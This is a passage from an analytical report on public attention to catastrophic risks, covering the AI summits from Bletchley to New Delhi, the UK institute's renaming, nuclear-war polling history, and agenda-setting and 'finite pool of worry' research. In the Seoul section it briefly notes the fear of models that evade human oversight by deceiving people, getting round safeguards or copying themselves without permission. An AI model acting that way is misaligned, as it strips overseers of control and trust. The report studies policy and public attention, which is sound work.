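### From Bletchley to New Delhi

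Governments have met four times to discuss AI and published a text each time, which provides an unusually good record of how their warnings have changed.

Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on the final text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Despite the summit's focus on frontier AI, this text was fairly broad. The governments called bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content "critically important" before they turned to frontier models, which they thought could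 do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They used the word "catastrophic" only there. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do what its makers wanted.

According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the Bletchley summit had two practical results: Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI risk.

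The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 no longer had "safety" in its title, and its agenda also covered other topics. Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, signed a longer text, which the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints. The ministers' text has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

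"Catastrophic" does not appear in any of them, but the ministers wrote of "severe risks" six times, and were far more specific about what they meant than the governments at Bletchley had been. They meant a model that could help someone outside government to make chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit, they planned to draft proposals on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first such agreement.

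According to a UK government press release, 16 companies, including OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below that level. This promise is stronger than anything in the other summit texts, but weaker than it sounds because the companies set the level themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

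France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris that month. The closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and called for action on inequality and help for developing countries. On safety, the signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no thresholds. Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

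A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Bletchley text uses the word "risk" 18 times, counting "risks" and "risk-based". The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted in full, never uses "risk" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

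One sentence in the New Delhi text seems to be adapted from the 2023 Bletchley text. At Bletchley the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Catastrophic risk in the text | Commitments on severe risk |
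|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" once | Scientific report, more cooperation on testing |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | "Severe risks" six times | Company frameworks, proposals for thresholds |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Praise for earlier summits' safety work | No thresholds |
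| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No mention of risk or safety | A voluntary platform for sharing tools and good practice |

The number of endorsements tripled between the first summit and the last, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. China, Russia, the United States and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi text. The coalition is impressive, but its members agreed to nothing directly relevant to advanced AI risk.

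### A safety institute becomes a security institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Britain had created the institute around the time of the first such summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

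Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's new name better reflected the priorities its team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start. One critic, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and said ministers had previously promised that the institute would deal with such harms.

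The government removed one set of present harms from the institute's scope but added another, since a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as the use of AI to make abuse images. These are terrible crimes, but they are no closer to human extinction than a biased hiring tool is, so the change did not narrow the focus to extinction as someone worried mainly about that risk might have hoped. Work on the most capable models seems to have continued under the new name. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, by then part of the Cabinet Office, still described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

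### Did breadth push safety off the agenda?

Governments began the summits with a focus on the safety of frontier models, but within three years they had agreed on a text that did not mention risk. Broadening the agenda does not seem to be enough to explain this change. At Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusion, yet in the same document they were more precise about dangerous capabilities than before, and companies made their strongest promises there.

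Between the Seoul and Paris summits, Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In Paris, Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kyle presented the renamed institute as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". By New Delhi, investment was a large part of the event, and Fortune ran a headline crediting the summit with a "$200 billion boost". Governments that see AI as a race for growth have an obvious reason to avoid texts about its dangers, whether the agenda is broad or narrow.

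Britain does not fully fit this explanation. Its government said it rejected the Paris statement partly because the text did not adequately address national security, but it then endorsed a New Delhi statement that contained even less about dangerous AI. It may have cared more about staying close to the United States, which also rejected the first statement and endorsed the second. Or it may have seen too little harm in a text made up of voluntary schemes to object to it.

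The New Delhi declaration also omits present harms. It does not mention bias, privacy or fairness, all of which the governments at Bletchley had called critically important. If attention to present harms had crowded out catastrophic ones, we would expect the declaration to include the present harms. Instead, it covers access to computing, skills and economic growth. The change was therefore from dangers to benefits, which is different from a campaign adding present harms to a warning about extinction.

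A weaker version of the first reading is still plausible. Once safety was one of three goals, a host with other priorities could give it a little less attention at each meeting without any government having to argue openly for dropping it. That would have been awkward at a meeting with a title like "AI Safety Summit". Four meetings are too few to test this, because the host, the title, the guest list and several of the governments changed almost every time. Negotiating drafts could be better evidence if they showed why a paragraph on severe risks was cut. Cutting it to make room for one on access to computing would point to the broader agenda as the cause, while cutting it at a particular government's insistence would point to politics.

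Until someone publishes those drafts, the institute is the most useful comparison. Britain narrowed its remit in the same week that the Paris summit closed on a broader agenda than Bletchley's, and both the institute and the summit had dropped the word "safety" from their titles. A broader scope can hardly explain why the institute dropped the word, since its remit was getting narrower. A general change in what governments wanted to hear about AI would explain both name changes.

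## Did nuclear weapons lose attention because other threats were added?

In the American record, which is the fullest, nuclear war had fallen off the public agenda by the end of the 1960s, returned in the early 1980s, and was fading again before the Berlin Wall came down. This pattern does not fit the claim that the Bulletin drew public attention away from nuclear weapons by adding climate change to the Doomsday Clock in January 2007. If it had, attention should have held up until then and dropped afterwards.

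### The polls since 1959

No pollster seems to have asked Americans the same question about nuclear war throughout this period, so the record combines polls that asked different questions. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) collects the polls for 1959 to 1969. The figures for the 1980s come from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), a study of whether people who fear war save less. Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism* covers 1996. Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (2020) reports two surveys from 2018 with about 3,500 people in total, and UNB's *Nuclear fears in US amid Russia-Ukraine war* reports a poll taken after Russia's 2022 invasion.

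| Year | What pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The nation's most urgent problem | 64% named war, especially nuclear war |
| 1965 | The nation's most urgent problem | 16% named war |
| 1969 | The two or three most important problems facing the nation | 2% named nuclear war, 63% Vietnam |
| 1983 | The chance of a world war within ten years | 52% put it at half or more |
| 1989 | The chance of a world war within ten years | 29% put it at half or more |
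| 1996 | Worry about terrorists using a weapon of mass destruction on a US city | 13% worried a great deal |
| 2018 | The chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in one's lifetime | About 44 out of 100 on average |
| 2022 | Concern that Russia would target the US with nuclear weapons | Close to half very concerned |

Only two pairs of rows are directly comparable, 1959 with 1965 and 1983 with 1989. Both pairs show steep falls, and both end long before 2007. The 1969 figure is strikingly low given that people could name two or three problems, which should have made them more likely to mention nuclear war.

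The 2018 figure, which looks high beside the others, measures a belief about risk, not how often people think about it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945 and found that such beliefs had hardly changed in four decades. Americans thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, pictured it as total destruction and seldom worried about it. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying from cancer, who admits she is afraid if asked but otherwise goes on with her life. The number of magazine articles and surveys about nuclear war, however, rose and fell with each crisis or treaty.

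Lytle and Karl's average is close to the estimates of between a third and a half recorded during the Cold War. The average deserves some caution because the most common answer was exactly 50, which the survey labelled "equally likely as unlikely" and which is a natural choice for someone with no idea. Lytle and Karl also found that most people gave the subject little thought, much as Fiske had.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that the development of the atomic bomb had been a bad thing rose from 17% in 1945 to 61% in June 1998. Growing approval of the bomb therefore does not explain why Americans stopped paying attention to it.

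### Fallout, the test ban and Vietnam

In the 1950s nuclear weapons did visible damage in peacetime. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and caused sickness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. By 1959 radioactive strontium was appearing in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned against the tests and against the arms race as a whole. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, frowning at a small girl. SANE was linking the present harm of fallout with the catastrophic harm of nuclear war, to use the terms applied to AI.

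In September 1963 the US Senate ratified a treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests. The treaty addressed fallout but not the weapons themselves, yet public attention to nuclear weapons collapsed. Magazines published far fewer articles about them. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, got 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer points out that the United States moved its tests underground and carried out more of them in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before.

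Boyer finds two popular explanations for the decline in attention insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people had numbed themselves to an unbearable prospect, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both explanations apply to the whole Cold War, so neither can explain why attention was high in 1960 and low in 1966. Boyer instead looks at what changed. Treaties and calmer relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, and tests that nobody could see were easy to forget. Officials promised a golden age of nuclear power, which Boyer thinks partly offset the fear of nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that neither side would attack if both could retaliate.

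Vietnam is the best example of crowding out in the record. Boyer quotes a political scientist who observed in 1971 that many people formerly concerned about nuclear policy had "shifted their attention to Vietnam". But Vietnam can't explain the start of the decline, because the Student Peace Union had already been gone for most of a year when the major American escalation came in February 1965. Boyer does not try to estimate how much of the decline each cause produced, and it is hard to see how anyone could when so much changed within a few years.

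SANE came closest in this period to broadening its focus. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Its executive director, Donald Keys, had written that SANE would much rather work on disarmament but had no real choice while the war went on. He later resigned over its alliance with the radical left.

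This seems to count against broadening, although SANE was mostly replacing one subject with another, and it was following the public. Some people who thought SANE had abandoned its purpose formed the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility to continue the old work, but that group was short-lived. One small failure is weak evidence, though it suggests that SANE might have found few listeners even if it had kept strictly to nuclear issues. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups to return to nuclear weapons in the late 1970s. Fear of radiation from power plants and worsening relations between Washington and Moscow also drew them back.

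### A narrow campaign that also faded

The movement that followed had an unusually narrow aim. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, suggested that American peace groups unite behind a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second goal. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

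In 1982 voters approved the nuclear Freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and in polls the following year support averaged 72%. Nurses, school administrators and 25 national labour unions endorsed it, many of them groups that had never taken a position on defence. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. Admirers of single-issue campaigning can fairly claim the Freeze as their best example, although that rally added a second issue with its theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs".

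However, the narrow demand does not explain when the movement grew. Meyer and Imig connect its growth to President Reagan's talk of "winnable" nuclear wars, which alarmed experts as well as the public. Nor did the narrow demand sustain the movement when conditions changed. Media coverage fell quickly after 1983, Reagan won re-election in 1984, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view, even though no one had added climate change to its agenda. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) attributes the decline partly to the movement's own success, because Reagan had responded to public pressure by returning to arms talks and proposing a missile shield that would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

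The sociologist David Meyer generalises from this in *How to Save the World*. He argues that protest shrinks once governments appear able to manage a danger, whether or not they have removed it. This pattern fits both 1963 and the mid-1980s. It also gives campaigners an uncomfortable choice, because winning a modest concession makes it harder to ask for the next one.

In 1987 the Freeze campaign needed a partner and merged with SANE, which had earlier dropped "Nuclear" from its name. The merged organisation, Peace Action, became the largest grassroots disarmament group in the country. SANE had lost several leaders and much of its nuclear work by changing its focus, but the change may also have helped it survive years when few people cared about disarmament.

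### A hot summer

Climate change came to public attention in a similar way. By the end of the 1970s most scientists thought the world would probably warm, and some had gone straight to the public to demand action. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) argues that these warnings attracted little notice until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988, when people could connect them with the weather they were having. As the memory of the drought faded, so did public interest, and global warming lost some of its standing as what Ungar calls a "celebrity" problem.

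Ungar thinks nuclear warnings also succeed when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". If so, which threats a Clock lists matters much less than whether something frightening has just happened. But Ungar's case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the event from that of the warning, because a few outspoken scientists made new and more urgent claims during the same summer, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). Without them, people might have seen the drought as just bad weather. An event probably draws attention to a threat only if somebody is ready to explain the connection.

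### After 2007

Nuclear weapons were already getting little public attention when the Bulletin's board widened the Doomsday Clock to cover other threats. In 1996 Senator Richard Lugar made nuclear terrorism the central issue of his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, and lost. In that year's Pew survey, 72% of Americans saw some chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction on a US city, but 59% said they were not worried. Within months of the board's decision, 25 years after the great antinuclear rally, The Nation wrote that the issue had been in "a shocking state of neglect" since the Cold War ended.

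Broadening might still have delayed a recovery in attention, which did stay low for years afterwards. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) was an attempt to find ways to make nuclear risk salient again. Yet concern came back within weeks when Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on high alert, even though the Clock had also covered the climate for fifteen years. Close to half of Americans were very concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on their country, and another three in ten somewhat concerned. Fear of a wider war has since grown. Ross (2026), in *Western countries see World War III coming*, reports that American, Canadian, British and French respondents thought a world war within five years more likely than not, and that the share expecting one had risen sharply in under a year.

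Protest did not return with the fear. In August 2023, with the war in its second year and a hit film about Robert Oppenheimer in cinemas, activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in their photographs. The Freeze had been aimed at a policy of the marchers' own government, while the danger in 2022 came mainly from Vladimir Putin, whom a march in Tennessee could hardly influence. Broadening may also have contributed, if the people who would have organised and funded a new Freeze were by then working on climate change.

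### What would show an effect

A convincing study would need a comparison group that the broadening did not reach. Suppose nuclear weapons made up 2% of stories before 2007 in newspapers that report the Clock every January, and 1.8% in newspapers that ignore it. If the shares then fell to 1.4% and 1.6%, the first group lost 0.6 percentage points and the second 0.2. The difference of 0.4 points would be an estimate of how much the broadening reduced the share of nuclear stories. It would be believable only if the two groups' shares had risen and fallen together before 2007 and their trends had diverged soon after. If the first group's share had been falling relative to the second's at the same rate since 2000, the cause would have to be something that began before the broadening.

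No such study seems to exist, and it would be hard to do. Everyone could see the new Clock at once, so newspapers that ignored it probably differed from the others in many ways. Climate change was also gaining attention for other reasons. The American Institute of Physics dates clear American reporting of the scientific consensus to around 2005, when films and ominous weather were also making the danger easier to picture. The board may have added climate change partly because people had begun to take it seriously, and that growing concern could have caused both the board's decision and any later drop in nuclear coverage.

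The polling data are too limited to show whether broadening had an effect. Lytle and Karl found few studies from the previous three decades that asked about the general threat of a nuclear attack. If 1% of people name nuclear weapons as the top problem, that is ten people in a poll of 1,000. If broadening halved that figure, five people would name them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The timeline rules out broadening as the cause of the main declines, but a small effect after 2007 could have gone unnoticed.

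### How far this carries over to AI

The nuclear case is least useful as a guide to AI where it depends on the bomb disappearing from view. After 1963 the weapons sat in silos and submarines, and most people never saw one. AI systems are becoming more capable while people use them at work and at home, and the damage they do is increasingly visible. Attention to AI in general is therefore unlikely to lapse as attention to the bomb did, whatever other threats campaigners add to their warnings.

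Attention to loss of control could still lapse, because few people will see that danger in their daily lives. The test ban is the closer parallel here. Fallout brought people into the campaign against nuclear weapons, and many left once the ban had dealt with it. A law that protected children from chatbots might be well worth having, but it could likewise lead people to leave the wider AI campaign. Safety promises from companies could reassure people much as arms treaties did, and useful AI products are a far more persuasive advertisement for the technology than the nuclear utopia officials described in the 1960s.

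Ungar suggested in 1992 that sudden scares might matter for future problems involving new technologies. An AI accident could draw attention to advanced AI risk as the drought did to global warming, but much would depend on the accident. A fatal error by a hospital's software would probably lead people to demand safer hospital software. They would think about machines escaping human control only if someone explained the connection and they found it plausible.

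## Does attention or worry given to one threat come at the expense of another?

When a new threat arrives, people usually read and talk less about older threats, but most don't become much less worried about them. Research on the COVID-19 pandemic suggests this, although some researchers who studied Twitter disagree with the finding about worry. The difference between attention and worry matters because opponents of broadening the category often assume that the total amount of public concern is fixed, so any increase in concern about climate change must reduce concern about AI. The history of nuclear weapons could not test that assumption because wars, treaties and elections were also changing public attention. Agenda-setting researchers, who study how some problems get public attention while others don't, have tried to measure the limits of public concern more directly.

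### Why problems compete

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, the course he thought public problems usually follow. At first specialists know about the problem but few other people care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the country can fix the problem. Next they learn what fixing it would take, which often includes giving up habits and arrangements that many of them like. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and interest declines. After that the problem gets occasional bursts of attention but seldom becomes a central concern again, although the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement often keep working.

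Downs added that while interest in one problem is declining, the public is usually becoming alarmed about another. This makes crowding out hard to detect. If the public was already tiring of an old threat, interest in it will fall as interest in the new one rises, even if the new threat did not cause the decline. In Ungar's account, interest in global warming faded along with the memory of the 1988 drought, and no rival threat is needed to explain the decline.

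*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, addresses how many problems can hold the public's attention at once, which Downs did not. It treats attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures and charitable foundations. Each arena has its own carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A problem's success in one arena helps it succeed in others, as when a senator holds a hearing on something in the newspaper and the newspaper then reports on the hearing. But a problem and the people promoting it need a steady supply of drama to keep their place.

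Definitions of the same problem also compete for attention. AI can be treated as a problem for jobs, children's safety or human survival, and a legislature that spends a week debating jobs can give AI plenty of attention without discussing loss of control.

Some limits on attention are easy to count. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the New York Times put seven or eight on its front page. When researchers let people name as many important problems as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Cable news had already added many hours of television by then, but Zhu saw little evidence that it had added issues, and the audience's time was still limited.

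Hilgartner and Bosk also describe an emotional limit. In their account, people deal first with the problems that affect them directly, and may then have little "surplus compassion" for the rest. On this view, warnings about AI catastrophe probably compete most with personal problems, such as paying the rent, regardless of which other catastrophes campaigners mention.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu turned the idea of competition into an equation. It gives the change, from one period to the next, in the share of the public that names an issue as the most important problem:

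ΔP = b Σᵢ (Mₜ₋₁ × Qₜ₋₁,ᵢ) − c Σᵢ (Nₜ₋₁,ᵢ × Pₜ₋₁)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔP | Change in the share of people naming the main issue |
| Pₜ₋₁ | Share naming the main issue in the previous period |
| Qₜ₋₁,ᵢ | Share naming a competing issue, i, in the previous period |
| Mₜ₋₁ | Number of news stories about the main issue in the previous period |
| Nₜ₋₁,ᵢ | Number of news stories about competing issue i in the previous period |
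| b and c | Constants, estimated from the data, for how strongly coverage moves people |
| Σᵢ | Sum over all the competing issues |

The term before the minus sign is recruitment, in which coverage of the main issue wins over people who had been naming something else. The term after it is defection, in which coverage of other issues draws people away. Because the formula multiplies stories by people, coverage has no effect if there is nobody left to persuade.

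Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people name AI, 20% climate change and 5% nuclear war. Last week the news carried 30 stories about AI, 10 about climate change and 20 about nuclear war, and b and c are both 0.004. AI gains 0.004 × (30 × 20 + 30 × 5), or 3 percentage points, and loses 0.004 × (10 × 10 + 20 × 10), or 1.2 points. Its share therefore rises by 1.8 points, to 11.8%. By the same calculation, nuclear war rises to 6.6% and climate change falls to 16.6%. Climate change loses the most because it had the least coverage and the most people to lose. The three shares still add up to 35%, since everyone who joins one issue has left another.

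Zhu tested the model on the three problems that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. The news data were counts of stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three networks' evening broadcasts over 48 weeks. The opinion data came from 16 national polls.

The results for the deficit and the Gulf matched the model's prediction. News about each issue drew people's attention away from the other, about equally in both directions but at different times. Attention shifted from the deficit to the Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the American-led forces prepared for war. It shifted from the Gulf to the deficit around the federal government's shutdown that October.

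The recession did not fit the pattern of competition. News about the deficit or the Gulf made more people name the recession, apparently because reporters on both stories kept speculating about damage to the economy. News about the recession had no statistically clear effect on the other two issues. Zhu called this one-way attraction, but still concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships ran in the predicted direction. Only two of those four were statistically significant, so the result is closer to two relationships for competition, two against and two unclear.

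Another reason for caution is that Zhu had to fill in most of the weekly opinion figures by drawing straight lines between polls, so the series contains fewer real measurements than it appears to. The test also assumed that people moved only among the three issues, which made up only about 40% of the answers people gave. And because the polls recorded totals, nobody can tell whether the people who stopped naming the deficit were the ones who began naming the Gulf. Zhu acknowledged the last two problems. The test does make a good case against studying one issue at a time. In a preliminary version, leaving out the rival issues made the effect of news coverage look 30% to 78% larger than it was.

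One-way attraction between issues may matter more for broadening than competition between them. News about the war and the deficit, either of which could cause a recession, raised concern about the recession, but news about the recession did not raise concern about the war or the deficit. One American test from 1990 is thin support for extending this pattern to technological threats. If it held, though, presenting AI as a possible cause of nuclear war would tend to make news about AI raise concern about nuclear war, which might satisfy the Bulletin but would not satisfy a campaigner worried about loss of control.

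Some related problems don't seem to compete for news coverage. Zhu mentions a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or rose with it. A reporter covering one disease can easily mention another, and a reporter covering nuclear issues can likewise mention AI.

### Counting three threats as one

In the invented example, AI gained nearly two points and climate change lost more than three. If the pollster had combined AI, climate change and nuclear war into one category called "threats to humanity", neither change would have been visible, because the category's share would have been 35% both before and after.

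The combined category might also have come top. With the economy at 25%, AI on its own at 10% would have been well down the list, while the combined category would have led by ten points. Legislators look at such lists, so a threat too small to be noticed alone could benefit from being part of a larger category. This is a respectable argument for broadening, and people who talk about "existential risk" as one subject are in effect making it.

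But the category's total share can grow while AI's share falls. Suppose a joint campaign raises the total from 35% to 40%, taking five points from the economy. Climate change could then have 17%, nuclear war 8% and AI 15%, which would be a good result for everyone involved. Or climate change could have 25%, nuclear war 8% and AI 7%. AI would then have lost almost five points, but the organisers could still honestly call the campaign a success because the total rose to 40%.

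Competition for attention has been observed within a single subject. In April 2014 the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea, killing more than 300 people, most of them high school students. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, tracked online news, blogs and tweets for four months and compared the attention given to two targets of blame: the Korean government, which had bungled the rescue, and the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu. As attention to one rose, attention to the other fell. This held for news outlets of different political leanings, so it did not depend on pro-government editors trying to change the subject, as many Koreans suspected they were.

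Jang and Park found much the same on Twitter and blogs, where space is practically unlimited. The natural explanation is that people's attention is limited, but Jang and Park also found signs that Twitter was following the news, so social media may have reflected a competition that began in newsrooms. The nationwide police hunt for Yu also played a part, because it gave reporters something new to write about every day.

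An AI warning that covers several harms can have the same problem. If it names both loss of control and a chatbot that has hurt a child, reporters will cover whichever harm involves someone to blame and an upcoming court case.

### Has the agenda grown?

Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, found that issues mainly competed for public attention between 1958 and 2020, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change as news moved from evening newspapers to smartphones. They used Gallup's "most important problem" polls to test whether issues tended to rise together or at each other's expense, and let those relationships vary over time. Their finding gives no sign that the public can attend to more problems now than in the 1950s, which would have made crowding out less of a worry.

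This balance could stay the same while the agenda's capacity grew, so it doesn't show that the capacity is fixed, as people sometimes assume. If the public could follow four problems in 1960 and six in 2020, for example, competition for the sixth place might be as strong as it once was for the fourth. Reporting the answers as shares also builds in some competition, because one problem's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls.

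Counting the problems that people name does not settle the question either. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (2018) does this for British and German polls, but also calculates an "effective number" of issues, which accounts for how attention is distributed. If 91% of people name the economy and nine other problems get 1% each, the list has ten issues, but nearly all the attention is on one. Earlier work by Zhu and Maxwell McCombs found that Americans' answers became more diverse between the 1950s and the 1990s. This means people spread their attention over more problems, but not necessarily that they had more attention in total.

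In *Consensus without focus*, Meirick and Edy (2019) suggest, more hopefully, that the news can widen the public's agenda by giving people shared concerns about things outside their own experience. Loss of control over AI is far outside most people's experience, so AI campaigners depend on this effect more than most campaigners do. Coverage of AI risk would still have to displace other stories in the newspaper, even if it didn't displace readers' other concerns.

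Peng and Zhu also found that issues involving materialistic values, which in this literature means economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterialistic values, such as quality of life and self-expression, were more likely to cooperate. Nuclear war seems to belong with physical security, and climate change is usually placed with quality of life. AI could go in either group, depending on whether people think of lost jobs, privacy or extinction. Campaigners can't infer from this that attention to climate change will increase attention to AI, or vice versa, but they have some reason to doubt that every pair of threats interacts in the same way.

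A threat can also rank low even when no other threat is competing with it for attention. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) compares two data series: the share of Americans worried about climate change and the share who think it should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The paper attributes the neglect of such problems to social learning, meaning that people pick up their priorities from others. If that is right, removing climate change from an AI warning would do little to raise AI's ranking, which would depend mainly on whether people saw those around them treating AI as urgent.

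### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people's emotional resources for worry are limited, like their attention, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. She first used this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment goes up and down, and other researchers later applied it to climate change.

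Before 2020, a fair amount of evidence suggested that worry about one threat reduces worry about others. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) mentions studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions, after floods and when people saw high political risk. Research on Japan's 2011 earthquake found that anxiety about nuclear accidents increased, while anxiety decreased about global warming and even about chemical food additives, which were unrelated to either.

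The largest body of data concerns the economy. Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times, and a rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term. The researchers thought the finite pool of worry explained this.

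The fall in concern about climate change after the 2008 recession may have another explanation besides a limited supply of worry. Someone who has lost a job may dislike the idea of paying more for petrol, and may find it comfortable to decide that scientists have exaggerated. Some of the lost concern did take the form of doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. Wanting to avoid higher prices might lead people to doubt the science, whereas it isn't obvious why having no worry to spare would.

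The main rival hypothesis is the "finite pool of attention", in which paying more attention to one threat leaves less for others. Worry need not behave the same way, since a person could stop reading about climate change for a month and still be just as worried about it. Worry could also spread, so that fear of one threat makes people more fearful in general. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, and it would be a form of spillover.

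### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually strong test of whether one worry drives out another. In early 2020 it became a major new worry almost everywhere within weeks, for reasons unrelated to public opinion on the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019. In June 2020, while the country was still under fairly strict lockdown, they asked 1,858 of those people the same questions again. Comparing the same people's answers over time ensures that a change in the results doesn't just reflect a change in who answered.

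Answers had changed very little. Three of four questions about how serious climate change was showed no significant difference. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. On four of five questions about whether climate change was real and man-made, people had become slightly more convinced.

Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43% said COVID-19 and 42% said climate change. For the whole world, even during the pandemic, 33% said COVID-19 and 55% said climate change.

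Attention to climate did fall. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets that carried a location from March 2019 to February 2020, and in 0.064% from March to August 2020, a fall of more than half. "Covid" appeared in 1.5% of these tweets in the later period.

One weakness of the British panel as a test of Weber's hypothesis is that it measured how serious and real people thought climate change was, and people can think a threat is serious without worrying much about it. Evensen and colleagues called for measures that focus more on emotion. They also pointed out that the youth climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and Britain's net-zero law came between their surveys, and that any of these might have raised concern and hidden a drop caused by the pandemic. They doubted this, because hearing about these events was not linked to any change in how serious people thought climate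 change was.

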